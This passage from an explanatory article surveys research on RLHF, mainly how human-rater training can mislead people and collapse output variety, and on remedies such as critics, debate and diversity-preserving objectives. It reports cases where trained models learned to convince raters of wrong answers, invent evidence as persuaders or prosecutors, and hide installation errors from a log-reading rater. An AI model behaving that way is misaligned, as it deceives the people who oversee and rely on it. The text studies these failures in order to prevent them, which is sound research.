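| Reading, LMArena votes | 9.4 | 40.8%, 48.2% | 46.7%, 70.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | 14.3 | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. The last column covers only questions the model got wrong both before and after training, so the wrong answers had become more convincing. In the first case, raters did worse than chance. The trained models invented evidence more persuasively and contradicted themselves less, and their programs were harder to read. One of these programs passed only 27% of the benchmark's tests, compared with 58% for the original model's program, but it passed every test the rater wrote.

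Wen and colleagues also trained models on the true answers instead. Correctness rose, but human approval rose only slightly or fell. In the reading task, the model chose the right answer more often but argued for it no better, and many raters marked themselves unsure. Training on these raters' approval would hardly have rewarded that improvement.

A later replication attempt casts doubt on how much the reading experiment shows about ordinary RLHF. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll found that the training code had cut each passage to a few hundred tokens. GPT-4o classified 86–88% of the questions as unanswerable from the remaining text. The language model therefore usually couldn't find the right answer, and the reward model, which received none of the passage, couldn't check it, so training could only improve how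 the argument sounded.

Chandna and colleagues then gave both models the full passage, switched to a newer language model and had it reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training. When they shortened the passage again, accuracy stayed close to chance. They tested only the reward based on LMArena votes and did not repeat the human study. The programming experiment had a milder version of the same fault, with about a third of the problem descriptions cut short.

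The figures in the table are therefore a poor estimate of how much a well-run training process would mislead people. They are better evidence of what happens when the reward is assigned without access to the facts. Training against such a reward produced arguments that also misled people who had the whole passage but not enough time to search it.

*Machine Bullshit* (2025) found that RLHF raised the share of AI assistants' answers with a perfect satisfaction rating by 48%, to more than 80%. It also increased empty rhetoric, weasel words, unverified claims and paltering, which means misleading people with true statements. On questions about political neutrality, these increases were between 4% and 10%.

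### What if raters see only part of the work?

A rater can reason well and still reward the wrong behaviour if they can't see something important. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) gives the example of an AI agent that has installed a graphics driver and may then install CUDA, a program that depends on it. The rater sees only a log. Installing both is worth 11, stopping after the driver is worth 1, and a failed attempt that appears in the log is worth −4. The agent can also hide a failure by suppressing error messages. Suppose a hidden failure is worth −5, because the user would want to know about it.

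If the log doesn't mention CUDA, the agent may have stopped after the driver or hidden a failure. A rater who gives the hidden failure a probability of p values such a log at

(1 − p) · 1 + p · (−5) = 1 − 6p

This is higher than −4 whenever p is below 5/6, so even a fairly suspicious rater prefers silence to an honest error message. Suppose p is 1/2 and the installation succeeds half the time.

| What the agent does | True value | Value to the rater |
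|---|---|---|
| Attempts CUDA and shows any error | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Attempts CUDA and hides any error | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| Stops after the driver | 1.0 | −2.0 |

RLHF would teach the agent to hide its errors, which Lang and colleagues call deceptive inflation. They also describe overjustification, in which the agent gives up real value to make a good impression, for example by printing an unwanted long log to prove that it did the job. They prove that if the same events always look the same to the rater, any strategy that seems best to the rater but isn't must involve at least one of these faults. The proof assumes unlimited comparisons, so collecting more of them would not help.

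Overjustification could happen in fiction too. A version of story D might open with the seal explaining that it is a seal and that bears sleep in winter. Hurried raters would probably choose this version more often than the original, even though it would be worse.

Lang and colleagues tried to correct the reward by modelling what the rater believes about the hidden events. Their method found the best strategy in three of four simulated tests, while ordinary RLHF found it in none. But a developer would have to know what raters believe about things they can't see, and sometimes even that isn't enough to work out the true reward.

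### What does a reward for persuasion teach?

Approval rewards persuasiveness only indirectly, but Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) rewarded it directly in *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*. They trained a reward model on more than 56,000 political conversations to predict how much a reply would change a person's opinion. At each turn, a language model then wrote at least 12 possible replies and sent the one with the highest score, which is best-of-N with persuasion as the reward.

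Choosing replies with a reward model moved opinions by a further 2.3 percentage points for open models with only basic chat training, but it also cut their share of accurate claims by 2.2 points. Models that leading developers had already trained extensively gained only about 0.6 points in persuasion, perhaps because their replies varied less and gave the reward model less to choose from. Imitating the most persuasive earlier conversations raised accuracy by 4.9 points, with no clear gain in persuasion.

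The more persuasive replies contained more factual claims, and accuracy tended to fall as the number of claims rose. The reward favoured replies with more claims and did nothing to keep those claims accurate. The inaccuracy itself doesn't seem to have made replies more persuasive, because when the researchers told a model to use made-up information, its claims became less accurate but no more persuasive.

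Listeners also did little to discourage false claims. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026), leading models instructed to persuade moved opinions 4.6 points more than elite human debaters did. The share of a persuader's claims that were false barely correlated (0.05) with whether listeners felt that their partner had lied, and accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion. Raters instructed to verify claims might do better, since these listeners were having a conversation rather than checking facts. Among people whom the researchers contacted again 5 to 10 months later, the persuasive effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9.

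Reinforcement learning can distort behaviour much more than choosing among 12 replies. In *Understanding and Reducing Misalignment in Persuasion Optimization* (Wei, Desai and colleagues, 2026), small models acted as prosecutors in historical trials from the Old Bailey, London's criminal court. They had to use a fixed list of evidence and were rewarded mainly for raising a juror's stated probability of guilt. With a stubborn juror who started at 10%, training increased one model's average gain from 49 to 86 percentage points, while invented claims rose from about one per trial to more than six.

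Logical arguments were also associated with larger changes in the juror's belief, so the model could earn a high reward without inventing evidence. But the reward did not distinguish between logical arguments and invented evidence. The same language model played the juror and identified the invented evidence, so the size of the effect may be different with people. The best results came from combining instructions about acceptable strategies, a few honest demonstrations and a penalty for misleading strategies. The penalty is easier to apply when someone can compare every claim with a list of evidence.

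### Can raters get help?

Another model can point out faults that a rater would miss. In *LLM Critics Help Catch LLM Bugs*, McAleese, Pokorny and colleagues (2024) trained language models to criticise code. On code with naturally occurring errors, people preferred the models' critiques to human ones 63% of the time, and the models caught more bugs than paid reviewers did. The models also found hundreds of errors in ChatGPT training data that raters had marked as flawless. They sometimes reported bugs that did not exist, but people working with a model caught about as many bugs as the model alone, with fewer false alarms.

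Critiques that list faults mainly protect raters from bad answers that look good. They could hurt story D further if the critic also missed the narrator and complained that the bear was absent. A critic may also share the blind spots of the model it checks. As training went on, Wei and colleagues' prosecutors became worse at recognising the same invented claims, even outside the trial. Training them to detect such claims did not reliably make them more honest.

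In a debate, two models argue for different answers and a rater decides between them. This could help an unfamiliar answer, because one side has to argue for it. For example, the debater for story D would point out who is narrating.

Early experiments on whether debate helps people answer reading questions had mixed results. Parrish and colleagues found no benefit in *Two-Turn Debate Doesn't Help Humans Answer Hard Reading Comprehension Questions* (2022). Khan, Hughes and colleagues found a large gain in *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), where people who could not see the passage answered 88% of questions correctly after a debate between models, compared with 60% without one. They still got about one in eight wrong, even though the debaters could settle disputes by quoting the passage. Debaters arguing over which story is more moving would have no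 such text to settle the question.

In the 2026 persuasion study, the AI lost its whole advantage over debaters who had trained against it when Hackenburg and colleagues made it write at human speed and length. Limits on length might therefore stop a debater from winning just by writing more.

Expert raters help when someone with training can see the difference between two answers. The trained writers who judged literary passages agreed with each other far more than general readers did. But knowledge gives only partial protection. In the 2026 study, the AI's advantage over human persuaders was 7.0 points among people who knew relatively little about the issue and 5.4 points among those who knew more. Expert reviewers also favoured the model's research proposals until other researchers had carried them out.

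Time may matter as much as expertise. In Wen and colleagues' reading task, groups of three to five people with no time limit determined the correct answers. Several readers with enough time could therefore settle questions that one reader could not settle in three minutes, but each label would cost many times more.

A strong model may also outperform the weak raters it learns from. OpenAI's *Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2023) tested this by replacing human raters with a small model at the level of GPT-2 and training the much stronger GPT-4 on its labels. With an added training term that favored GPT-4's own confident answers, GPT-4 performed close to the level of GPT-3.5 on language tasks. The gains were much smaller on the task a reward model performs, predicting which of two chatbot answers people would prefer.

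*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) attributes the limits mainly to the quality of the weak supervisor and to the training objective. For one class of problems, it proves that, under certain assumptions, the strong model's error is lower than its supervisor's by at least the amount they disagree. For example, if the supervisor's error is 0.30 and the disagreement is 0.10, the strong model's error is at most 0.20. If the strong model copies every label, the two never disagree and no gain is guaranteed. According to the paper, too much training leads to this kind of copying.

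Weak supervision, like a majority vote, works best when the supervisor's mistakes have no pattern. If raters consistently treat an unusual narrator as an error, a strong model can learn to repeat that mistake reliably.

### How can training reward a move that experts doubt?

In March 2016, Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo played the board game Go against Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players. Its 37th move in the second game was so unusual that professional commentators at first wondered whether it was a mistake. DeepMind reported that AlphaGo's model of human play put the chance of a human playing that move at about 1 in 10,000. AlphaGo won that game, and the match by four games to one.

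AlphaGo began by imitating strong human players. It then played against versions of itself, with a reward that depended only on who won. The results also trained a second network to estimate the chance of winning from any position. During a match, AlphaGo looked ahead through possible continuations and compared them using these estimates, so a move that people rarely played could still rank highest. A reward based on expert opinion could have eliminated the same move.

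Winning one game doesn't prove that a particular move was good, since AlphaGo might have won anyway. Suppose an unusual move wins 60% of games and the usual one 55%. After 750 games with each, the expected gap in win rates is only about twice its standard error. But this error is random and doesn't favour familiar moves, and a program can easily play the extra games.

Software tests also reward results instead of approval, but only for what they cover. Wen and colleagues' model learned to write convincing but faulty programs when it was rewarded for passing the two easiest tests. When they required a program to pass every test in the benchmark, correctness improved. A formal proof allows a stricter check, because a program can verify each step from the axioms to the conclusion. People still have to check that the formal statement expresses the problem they meant to solve, and a valid proof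 can be ugly or uninteresting.

Many open-ended tasks have no comparable check. A company can follow a strategic recommendation only once, and luck affects the result. An experiment can test a research idea, but it takes far longer than a rater's judgement. Historical interpretation and ethical advice may contain verifiable facts, but those facts don't show which answer is wisest.

Fiction, poetry and humour can't be checked against a result that is independent of people's opinions, even later. Sales, prizes and how many people finish a story all depend on readers too, although readers who return to a story years later have had much longer to understand it than a rater gets.

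## Which changes to training help rare, better answers win?

Even without an independent way to check the quality of fiction, developers can change how training treats unusual answers that raters like. Besides resetting the reference model, refining rubrics and hiring expert raters, they can choose different comparisons, change the training objective, reward rare successes or prompt the finished model differently.

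Researchers designed most of these methods to restore variety, which doesn't always improve a model's best work, since 30 stories can have different names, settings and themes and all be equally mediocre. A fair test would take the same number of answers from the new model and from an ordinarily trained one, and have independent judges compare the best of each. A model whose answers vary more in quality can win this test even if its average is lower.

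### Choosing the comparisons

Developers often create training pairs for DPO by scoring several answers to a request and pairing the highest with the lowest. Suppose a reward model gives 2 to story A (competent and familiar), 1.8 to story D (odd and very good) and 0 to story B (rambling). The usual method pairs A as the preferred answer with B as the rejected one, which makes an already common story more common.

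*Diverse Preference Optimization* (Lanchantin and colleagues, 2025) introduces DivPO, which pairs a rare good answer with a common bad one. With a quality threshold of 1.5, stories A and D both pass. Story D is rarer, so DivPO trains the model to prefer it to story B, even though the reward model scores D slightly below A. But DivPO picks the rarest answer that passes, which may not be the best. If another story were rarer still and scored 1.6, it would take story D's place.

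*Modifying Large Language Model Post-Training for Diverse Creative Writing* (Chung and colleagues, 2025) keeps the usual comparisons but gives more weight to those whose winner departs further from the other answers. Suppose stories A and B are 0.2 apart in meaning, and story D is 0.6 from each. The average distance from the others is 0.4 for A and B and 0.6 for D, so a comparison that D wins counts 1.5 times as much as one that A wins. If a reward model learns only from votes between A and D, the odds it fits are

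odds of D over A = 1.5 × (votes for D / votes for A)

Story D therefore gets the higher reward if it wins more than 40% of the votes. That could make up for a modest typicality bias, but it would equally help an odd story that deserved to lose 55 to 45. At β = 0.1, the weighting alone would multiply story D's odds against story A by about 58.

Both rules would improve a model's best work only if unusual answers are often better than their scores suggest.

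### Changing the objective

The KL penalty combines two quantities:

KL(π ‖ π₀) = H(π, π₀) − H(π)

The cross-entropy H(π, π₀) is high when the trained model gives answers that the base model finds unlikely. The entropy H(π) is high when the trained model spreads its probability over many answers. Ordinary training gives both the same weight, β. In Soft Preference Learning, Slocum and colleagues give entropy a weight of its own, here called λ, and maximise

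E[r(x, y)] + λ · H(π) − β · H(π, π₀)

The ideal solution is

π(y | x) ∝ π₀(y | x)^(β/λ) · exp(r(x, y)/λ)

This takes the probabilities from ordinary training, raises them to the power β/λ and rescales them. In the original four-story example, where β was 1, raising λ from 1 to 2 increases story D's share from 9% to 18% and cuts story A's from 75% to 52%. Someone who draws four stories then has a 55% chance of getting story D at least once, up from 32%. The combined share of the two weak stories also rises, from about 15% to 30%.

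Raising every probability to the same power doesn't change their order, so the lead that story D needs to overtake story A still depends on β, not λ. Soft Preference Learning can therefore make a rare good answer easier to find, but not make it the most likely answer.

Slocum and colleagues trained Mistral-7B on Anthropic's preference data and compared their method, Soft Preference Learning, with DPO at higher sampling temperatures. Raising the temperature changes each token's probability separately, which soon produces nonsense words. They paired each of three quality measures, including GPT-4o-mini's judgments, with each of three diversity measures. Soft Preference Learning gave a better trade-off between quality and diversity than a higher temperature in all nine pairings.

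The mathematics experiments came closer to testing the best answers, because they gave models up to 128 attempts at each problem. On the hardest school-level problems, Soft Preference Learning outperformed DPO by 10% at 128 attempts, and it needed only 84 attempts to match DPO's result with 128. Ordinary DPO did better on easy and medium problems. The method therefore improved the best of many attempts on hard problems but made the first attempt somewhat worse. A program can pick out the correct attempt in mathematics, but it can't do this for stories.

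*Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* proposes a different change, inverse probability scaling. In ordinary policy-gradient training, common answers get larger updates, so a decent answer can crowd out a superb one. Inverse probability scaling divides each answer's reward by how often the model currently gives that answer. In theory, the model then gives each answer in proportion to its reward. If a superb answer earns 1, a decent one earns 0.8 and a hundred worthless ones earn 0, the superb answer makes up 56% of the outputs and the decent one 44%.

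But producing answers in proportion to their reward favours the best ones only weakly. If the hundred worthless answers earned 0.1 each, the superb answer's share would fall to 8%. Human preferences also don't provide a suitable scale, because the zero point of a Bradley-Terry reward is arbitrary. Rewards of 3 and 1 would give a 75–25 split, while rewards of 13 and 11, which express the same preference, would give 54–46. And since two long stories almost never match word for word, developers would have to decide which ones count as the same answer.

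The experiments used tasks without human raters. On one benchmark, language models had to find as many valid solutions as possible. Compared with GRPO, the new method raised the share of solutions found from 16% to 44% on a causal reasoning task and from 32% to 90% on a task about three-dimensional shapes. All valid solutions counted equally, so this was a gain in variety. The method adds little computation but needs enough samples to estimate frequencies. With only four samples per request, the share found on the causal task was 18%.

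A test on drug design gives more evidence about quality. With a budget of 10,000 reward evaluations, the method found 7,371 different molecules scoring above 0.80, compared with 5,695 for REINVENT, an established method. Above 0.85, it found 1,580, compared with 418. The larger proportional gain at the higher threshold suggests that the method improved the top of the range as well as variety. The scores combined binding strength and ease of synthesis, and the experiment didn't test the molecules in a laboratory.

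### Rewarding unlikely successes

*Rewarding the Unlikely* (2025) corrects GRPO for checkable tasks by giving unlikely correct answers more reward than likely ones. Suppose a model writes eight proofs. Four use the same standard argument, one uses a rare argument that also works, and three fail. Marking proofs only as right or wrong gives all five correct ones the same reward. The correction gives the rare correct proof more reward than the standard ones, while the failed proofs still get none, however original they are.

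Human ratings would need to rule out failures almost as reliably. Suppose 1 in 100 unusual stories is excellent, and a reward model passes 90% of the excellent ones and 5% of the others. Out of 1,000 unusual stories, it would pass 9 excellent ones and about 50 others, so about 85% of the bonuses would go to stories that aren't excellent. For 90% of the bonuses to go to excellent stories, the reward model could pass only about 1 in 1,000 of the others.

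Expert readers could make up some of the difference. Developers could ask several of them to read only the 59 stories that passed, which would cost much less than paying them to read all 1,000. Developers would also need to measure how rare a story's idea is, not how rare its wording is.

### Keeping a novelty bonus from rewarding nonsense

A novelty bonus rewards any difference from other answers. Suppose a model is asked for a story about a bear, and the reward is the answer's quality plus twice its distance from other answers. A sound story with a quality of 1 and a distance of 0.1 scores 1.2. A soup recipe with a quality of 0 and a distance of 0.9 scores 1.8, so training would favour the recipe.

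*Forty Shades of Blue* (2026) introduces MoDA, a method that limits this problem with a quality threshold. During training, one model answers each request in six numbered roles, with plain instructions such as "You are role 3". An answer earns a bonus for its distance in meaning from the nearest of the other five, but only if a reward model scores it at or above the threshold. Penalties for excessive length, the wrong language and bad formatting discourage other easy ways to look different.

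The threshold comes from the scores of five answers that the model gave to the same request before training:

threshold = lowest score + a · (highest score − average score)

The constant a controls how strict the threshold is. If the five scores are 2, 3, 4, 5 and 6, and a is 0.5, the threshold is 3. That would exclude the recipe but allow stories worse than the old average.

The quality part of the reward also levels off above the threshold. With illustrative settings, raising a story's score from 3 to 6 adds 0.9 to its reward, but raising it from 6 to 10 adds only 0.09. MoDA therefore does little to turn a good unusual story into an excellent one. A stricter threshold would help only if the reward model scored excellent stories higher than good ones.

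The experiments used Qwen3-8B. When asked 100 times to name a shade of blue, the trained model gave 40 different shades, compared with 18 before training. Its diversity score was 0.482, compared with 0.274 for the strongest DivPO baseline. Its average single-attempt score on seven general tests was 10.3 percentage points higher than the original model's and 7.0 points higher than DivPO's. These tests cover skills such as mathematics and following instructions, so they show that the added variety didn't damage general ability, but they don't compare the models' best stories. Training requires a reward model to score every answer, and users must sample from several roles to get the extra variety.

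### Training on more varied examples

Much of a model's variety can disappear during supervised fine-tuning, before any preference training. In *PRISM*, Xu, Zhu and colleagues (2026) therefore changed the example answers used at this stage. For creative writing, they collected stories from eight other models and selected sets that covered many kinds of story. They also added random noise to the model's internal representation of a few special tokens, during both training and use. The model learned to give different kinds of answers in response to different noise.

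On a set of story prompts, this raised Qwen2.5-7B's average quality score from 36.1 to 51.0 out of 100 and its diversity from 30.2 to 41.4. Ordinary fine-tuning reached 43.7 for quality and 30.9 for diversity. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and GPT-4o judged the quality. The higher average doesn't show that the best of the 30 stories for each prompt improved, which Xu and colleagues could have tested with the same stories.

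The PRISM experiments included tests with many attempts per problem in mathematics and programming, using a version of Llama 3.1 8B. With 64 attempts per problem, PRISM solved seven problems (23.3%) in a 2024 mathematics competition, compared with three (10.0%) for ordinary fine-tuning, a difference of only four problems. On four programming tests with 256 attempts, the gains were all under two percentage points. The main drawback is having to collect several good answers to every training request.

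In *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse*, Springer, Advani and colleagues (2026) start earlier, in pretraining, by putting a short description of each document's content before its text. During fine-tuning, the model learns to write from such descriptions, but the training signal doesn't change how it chooses them. The finished model first picks a description and then writes the answer. In principle, it could still plan a story about a waiting seal after fine-tuning had improved its prose.

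In a model with 2.5 billion parameters, this method closed about 85% of the gap in story diversity between the base model and an ordinarily fine-tuned one. The measure covers features such as genre and location, so it doesn't show whether the best stories got better. Developers can't easily add the method to an existing model because it changes the pretraining data.

### Asking the finished model for more

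Zhang and colleagues, who proposed typicality bias as a cause of mode collapse, also suggest a remedy that requires no training. In verbalized sampling, the user asks the model for several answers and the probability of each, for example five jokes about coffee. Asking for one joke tends to produce the most typical one, but asking for several with probabilities should bring the output closer to the variety the model learned in pretraining.

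The researchers tested this on models including GPT-4.1, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude 4 Sonnet. They generated 30 answers to each request and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

| Task | One answer at a time | Plain list of five | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4 | 18.3 | 21.9 |
| Stories | 22.2 | 29.6 | 34.7 |
| Jokes | 30.0 | 58.8 | 62.5 |

Verbalized sampling made answers 1.6 to 2.1 times as diverse as asking for one at a time. Most of this gain came from asking for a list. Asking for probabilities as well raised diversity by only another 6% to 20%. After DPO, verbalized sampling also brought the Tulu model back to 66.8% of its pretrained diversity.

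Zhang and colleagues also report a 25.7% gain in human evaluation, but raters judged how different two outputs were, not how good they were. The figure matches the result for poems, where the average rating rose from 1.90 to 2.39 on a four-point scale, compared with 2.07 for a plain list.

Claude 3.7 Sonnet scored quality separately. The poems' average quality stayed close to that of other prompting methods. Smaller models gave somewhat worse answers when they had to produce several at once, while larger models improved with a version of the method that had them reason first. These averages don't show whether the best of the 30 poems was any better.

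Later results cast doubt on whether asking for probabilities helps. In *No Single Best Model for Diversity*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) compared verbalized sampling with a plain request to list every answer the model could think of. Their measure adds up the quality of all the distinct answers and divides by the highest possible score. On open-ended requests with 50 answers each, GPT-4o scored 11.0% with the plain request, 8.7% when the list also had to include probabilities and 7.3% with the original verbalized sampling prompt. Llama 8B scored 10.0% with the plain request and about 9% with either kind of verbalized sampling. On simple questions with a fixed set of answers, adding probabilities sometimes helped Llama slightly.

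These results don't necessarily contradict the earlier ones, because Zhang and colleagues' plain lists had only five items. But they do suggest that users who want many different answers can ask for a long list. This may not recover all the variety that training removed. Springer and colleagues found that asking for several stories at once made the outputs of instruction-tuned Qwen and Llama models more varied, but still much less varied than those of their base models.

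Long lists also reduce quality. Liu and colleagues collected 50 answers per request from models chosen at random from a group of 18. Asking for one answer at a time produced about 14 distinct answers, and a reward model rated the average quality of all 50 at 4.9 out of 10. Asking for a full list produced about 28 distinct answers, with an average quality of 3.7. Answers also tended to get worse further down the list. The full list had a higher total score because it contained more distinct answers, but that doesn't mean its best answer was better.

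Someone still has to find the best answer on the list. A reward model with a typicality bias may pick story A even when story D is on the list, and a reader who doesn't trust the reward model may have to read 50 stories.
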